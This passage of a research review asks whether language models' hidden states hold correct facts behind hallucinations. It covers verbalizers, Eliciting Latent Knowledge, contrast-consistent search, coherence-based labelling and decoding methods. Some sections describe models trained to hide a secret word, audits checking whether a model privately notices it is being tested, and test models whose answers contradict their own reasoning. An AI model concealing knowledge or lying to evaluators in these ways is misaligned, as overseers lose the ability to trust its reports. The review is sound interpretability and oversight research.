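Bersia and Gaintseva found that training a verbalizer on the model it will describe can make it less accurate. They trained some verbalizers on states from the original Qwen3-8B and others on states from versions that were hiding a word. For targets trained only on giving hints, verbalizers trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for verbalizers trained on a target with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a target with the same secret.

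These oracles still encoded the word, since a probe could identify it from their hidden states near the last layers well above chance, although the logit lens often ranked it low. Removing the effect of the extra training from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the word's probability. An oracle trained on the target that hid "leaf" had trouble reporting "leaf" but could still report "moon", even when one target hid both words. An oracle's failure to report a fact is therefore poor evidence that the target does not represent it.

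This closely resembles the failure that people suspect causes hallucinations, in which a model's states contain the right word but the model writes another. Here, a particular kind of training caused the failure, and the word was ordinary.

A user also needs to know when to trust a verbalizer's answer. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

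| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 56–78 points | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 6–18 points | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability when choosing from 20 words | 53–65% | 8–13 points | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement among repeated answers worked much better. In one example with the secret word "blue", the oracle wrote 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, but the agreement was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one. Choosing from a list worked best, but the list must contain the right answer, and someone trying to correct a hallucination usually has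 no such list.

### Has a verbalizer recovered a fact that the target got wrong?

No one appears to have published a test of whether a model's hidden states, translated into text, reveal the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. To test this, researchers could collect questions that the model answers wrongly, give the hidden states from before each wrong answer to a verbalizer, which translates them into text, and count how often that text contains the right answer.

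Some experiments come close to testing whether hallucinations reflect knowledge the model can't express. Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions helped Qwen3-8B identify authors' traits, but those were properties of a text in its input, not facts it had to recall. In secret-word experiments, the word is stored in the target model's parameters, but the model withholds it because of its training rather than getting it wrong by accident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem while its written calculations kept giving the correct answer, 24. No verbalizer was needed to recover the correct answer because the model had already written it.

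A convincing test would have to address Li and colleagues' objection. Researchers could give the verbalizer the same questions as plain text, to find out what it already knows, and then give it states from a model that has never learned the facts. Only answers that depended on the states of the model being studied would count as evidence. LLaMA2-7B's error about the capital of Canada would be a good place to start, because the logit lens already shows "Ottawa" in the middle layers. Researchers who search hidden states for truth directly, without translating them into text, also have to show what they have found.

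Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic are also cautious, writing that readers should treat individual factual claims in the descriptions from natural language autoencoders with skepticism. They still call the method "a powerful complement to existing interpretability techniques" and plan to use it in future pre-deployment audits to check whether a model represents that it is being tested without mentioning it.

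## Recovering an answer without already knowing it

Ruscio and Thompson had to supply the right token for their edit. A method that corrects hallucinations in practice has to find the right answer itself and leave answers that are already right unchanged. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, and a method corrects ten wrong answers but makes ten right ones wrong, accuracy stays at 30%. A method can also make a model more truthful by making it decline to answer more questions, which removes false statements without recovering any facts.

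### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general version of this problem. Its example is a model that predicts what a camera will record. Some futures look fine on camera only because someone has tampered with the camera. The model may represent the tampering, but people who see only the predicted video would not know about it. The problem is how to train the model to report what it represents.

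One approach is to train the model on questions whose answers people can check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that a model trained this way could learn to be either a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Both give the same answers when the judge is right, so training on those cases cannot favour either one. Their answers differ when the judge is wrong, but then the judge's labels reward the simulator.

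The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, sees the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC held a prize competition for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000.

Most factual hallucinations are an easier case because someone can look up the right answer and use it as a label. But the same ambiguity arises with common misconceptions, where a method could learn what people believe instead of what is true.

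### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid human labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", one of which must be true.

The researchers record the model's hidden state for each statement. They subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone doesn't separate the two groups. A probe then gives the statements probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all questions:

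loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalizes uncertainty, because otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by always giving 0.5.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

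To answer a question, the method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the first row, this gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

Across five older models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The four-point gain over the models' outputs is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many questions the models answered correctly but CCS got wrong. The difference also varied by model, from a gain of 13 points for T5 to a loss of two for RoBERTa.

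CCS was most useful when a prompt misled the model. After the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still got 83.8%. Such prompts did not mislead most of the other models.

Training the probe requires no labels, but swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged, so training can't determine which is which. Burns and colleagues used labels to pick the more accurate assignment for their reported results, though they also describe a way to choose without labels. CCS also only scores answers it is given. To recover "Ottawa", a user would have to ask about Ottawa or take it from the model's own samples.

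### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize this loss without detecting truth. The probe could instead detect any property that some questions have and others lack, such as ending with the word "Banana". If it sets *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 for questions with the property, and does the reverse for the rest, both terms of the loss are zero for every question, whatever the right answers are.

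The proof shows that such probes can exist, not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

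They also added a sentence about what a character named Alice thought of the review, and the probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half the probes still learned her opinion on the topics those views covered. Like the human simulator, these probes gave consistent and confident answers, but the answers tracked what someone believed.

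Herrmann and Levinstein's truth probes failed on negated sentences, which gave a further reason for doubt. Their warning that other properties can coincide with truth also applies to CCS. If most people believe a statement, they reject its negation, so a probe for popular belief would satisfy the CCS loss just as well as a probe for truth.

A later method, introduced in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups similar hidden states and normalizes each group separately to remove distracting features before the search. But the paper notes that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge either.

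### When the instruction hides a judgment

A probe can also fail on a negated question even when the model's judgment is intact. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions and then judge their own answers. They trained a linear probe on states from the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" and tested it on states from the negated question, which asked whether the answer was incorrect.

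| What judged the answer | AUROC on the negated question |
|---|---|
| The model's own yes or no | 0.665 |
| The original probe | 0.650 |
| The probe after the correction | 0.802 |
| A probe trained on the negated question | 0.805 |

For the correction, Jang and colleagues compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions. The differences were mostly in a few directions, typically about eight, so they removed those directions from the probe. This step needed no labels, although training the probe required them.

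Here the model has a usable judgment, but a confusing instruction often keeps it from expressing that judgment, even though both "yes" and "no" are available. With the ordinary question, the probe scored 0.815, and the published averages imply that the model's own verdicts scored about 0.79, so the probe could recover little that the model hadn't already expressed. The probe only judges a proposed answer and does not supply a better one.

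### Labels that predict one another

Work on eliciting answers without labels has since moved from probes to whole sets of judgments. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has a pretrained model label a collection of claims as true or false. It searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other:

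score = *α* · (sum of log p(label, given all the other labelled claims)) − (number of contradictions)

Here *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other three. The logarithms of these probabilities sum to about −0.4. If a scrambled set of labels lowers each probability to 0.6, the sum falls to about −2, so ICM scores the first set higher. The penalty for contradictions helps stop ICM from labelling everything "true".

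The search starts with about eight random labels. It then labels one claim at a time, repairs contradictions, and keeps changes that raise the score, along with a few that don't. Finally, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

They tested ICM on solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), answers to TruthfulQA, and pairs of chatbot responses ranked by helpfulness and harmlessness (Alpaca). The maths test used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the other two used one with 70 billion.

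| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels were reference labels for the first two tasks and ordinary human ratings for Alpaca. ICM nearly matched or exceeded training on these labels, but it worked only for concepts already prominent in the model. It did no better than chance when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun.

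### Problems with coherence

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods capture most of ICM's gains. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so much of the improvement must come from showing the model what kind of task it faces. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap.

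The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem because, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for that test came from the answer key. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if the key gave them the same label, and different labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model could tell that London was wrong, the rule marked Rome and Moscow wrong too. ICM's 90.9% on this test therefore probably overstates what it could do without the key.

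Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their run on Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to 46%. With training sets of about 30,000 examples, correct labels raised accuracy by about another ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods they tested improved less, if at all.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can work. It treats the pretrained model as the best available starting point for judging which answers fit together, because the model has learned from so much text. But if that text repeats a falsehood often enough, the false answer may fit with the others as well as the true one does.

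In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several related methods on harder data. When the prompt described a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

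The methods were also roughly as confident on political value judgments, which have no factual answer, as on maths solutions. This is a particular problem for hallucinations, because an elicitation method should give low confidence when the model has stored nothing about a question. These results suggest that the method may confidently pick an answer anyway.

Even checking whether a method has found what a model believes is hard. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 test models whose written reasoning revealed beliefs that their answers contradicted. Detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Only a detector that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of evidence to verify the beliefs.

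### Pushing hidden states towards truth

A method can also try to change the model's answer directly. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes on individual attention heads in LLaMA-7B to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. They then changed the outputs of the heads with the best probes as the model wrote:

*x*′ = *x* + *α* *σ* *θ*

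Here *x* is the head's output, and *θ* is the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. *σ* is the typical spread along that direction, and *α* sets the strength of the push. With a spread of 0.2 and a strength of 15, the output moves 3 units towards "true". The push is the same for every question, so it doesn't contain the answer to any of them. The method needs true and false labels for other answers, but labels from about 80 questions were enough.

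In the original results, the main score for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Alpaca's informative rate fell only from about 99% to 98%, so abstention explains little of its gain. In Vicuna, another tuned version, the informative rate fell from about 93% to 84%, so some of the gain in truthfulness came from less informative answers.

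However, the method improved the models' ranking of right and wrong answers much less. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Alpaca improved from 27.8% to 31.9%, and in one test LLaMA-7B improved only from 25.7% to 25.9%. If the push had mainly brought out stored facts, we would expect the right answers to rise further in the ranking. It may instead have made the models less likely to repeat popular claims.

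The gains were also smaller on other questions. Without retraining, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at choosing between a right answer and a plausible false one rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA itself, putting labelled examples in the prompt produced a better main score than the intervention, 49.5% compared with 43.5%.

### Comparing early and late layers

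*DoLa* (2023) introduced a method that leaves the hidden states unchanged. The method considers only tokens that are reasonably probable at the final layer, and divides each token's final probability by its probability at an earlier layer to find the tokens whose probability has grown most.

Suppose the probability of "Texas" rises from 25% to 50% between the two layers, while that of "Louisiana", the right answer, rises from 8% to 40%. DoLa favours "Louisiana" because its probability has grown fivefold, while that of "Texas" has only doubled. DoLa needs no labelled answers, but it helps only if the right answer's probability grows by a larger factor. If "Louisiana" had started at 25% and "Texas" at 8%, DoLa would have favoured "Texas" and strengthened the error.

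DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA score for answers that were both truthful and informative from 26.9% to 40.8%. Da Silva and colleagues had shown, using multiple-choice tests on newer models, that such gains are unreliable. Sun (2026) found the same when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote its own answers, in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. Sun reimplemented DoLa, inference-time intervention (ITI), and contrastive decoding, which compares probabilities from two models rather than from two layers of one model.

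| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both | Change in "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token (greedy) | 66% | 69% | 59% | – |
| DoLa, best of seven versions | – | – | 60% | −1 point |
| ITI, best strength | 68% | 65% | 56% | −2 points |
| Contrastive decoding | 93% | 61% | 57% | −2 points |

Sun tested DoLa on 200 questions and the other methods on 100, and compared each method with greedy decoding on the same questions in the same run. These samples are too small to show that the methods do harm, but gains as large as those originally reported should have been visible.

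Contrastive decoding scores very well on truthfulness, but its gain came from more cautious answers rather than newly recalled facts. The share of answers that were truthful but uninformative rose from 7% to 36%.

Sun also counted how many answers each of three other methods improved and spoiled on all 817 TruthfulQA questions.

| Method | Failing answers that passed | Passing answers that failed |
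|---|---|---|
| Slightly random sampling | 61 | 53 |
| A trained module that adjusts the logits | 72 | 88 |
| The model criticizes and revises its answer | 68 | 43 |

The trained module repaired 72 answers, but this is no evidence that it recovered facts, because even a little randomness changed more than 100 results. Only self-criticism had a clear net gain, and that gain depended on which model judged the answers. It was 3.1 points with the original judge, a Llama model, but became a loss of 3.9 points with GPT-6 Astra.

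### Training models to recall facts

If a fact is stored but hard to reach, training might make it easier to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests having the model write questions and answers to add to its pretraining text. For models that reason before answering, a simple cue in the prompt helps a little without further training. Ma and Hewitt found that such a cue raised gpt-oss-20b's recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions.

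In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) got much larger gains by training models to answer directly, without reasoning. They used reinforcement learning on up to 10,000 questions per dataset, rewarding the model when another model judged its answer correct. The method therefore needs correct answers only during training. They removed any test question that asked for a fact in the training set.

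| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

These gains come from new correct answers, because declining a question can't raise accuracy. On Natural Questions, at least 23% of Llama's wrong answers must have become right, and more if the training also made some right answers wrong. Qwen2.5-72B gained 15 points on the same test, so the effect is not limited to small models.

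Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each question before training, to see which errors training would correct. On Natural Questions, it corrected about half of the errors on questions where 9 to 16 of the samples had been right, and 6–13% where none had been. As in *Inside-Out*, a right answer missing from the samples might still have appeared with more sampling.

When the researchers drew 256 answers per question, the original models produced nearly as many right answers as the trained ones. Training therefore seems mainly to have raised the probability of answers the models could already produce occasionally. This supports the modest version of the claim, in which a model can produce the right words but usually produces others.

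Part of the gain may come simply from learning which answers are common. PopQA repeats a few kinds of question, such as asking for someone's occupation, so a model could improve this way. On PopQA, ordinary training on correct answers produced 73–96% of the improvement that reinforcement learning did. This explanation is less likely for Natural Questions, where ordinary training changed accuracy by less than three points.

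The most useful training questions were those with no right answer among the 128 samples. Training on these alone gave 83% of the full gain, because right answers occasionally turned up during training and the reward then made them more likely. On SimpleQA, right answers were so rare that there was little to reward, and accuracy hardly changed.
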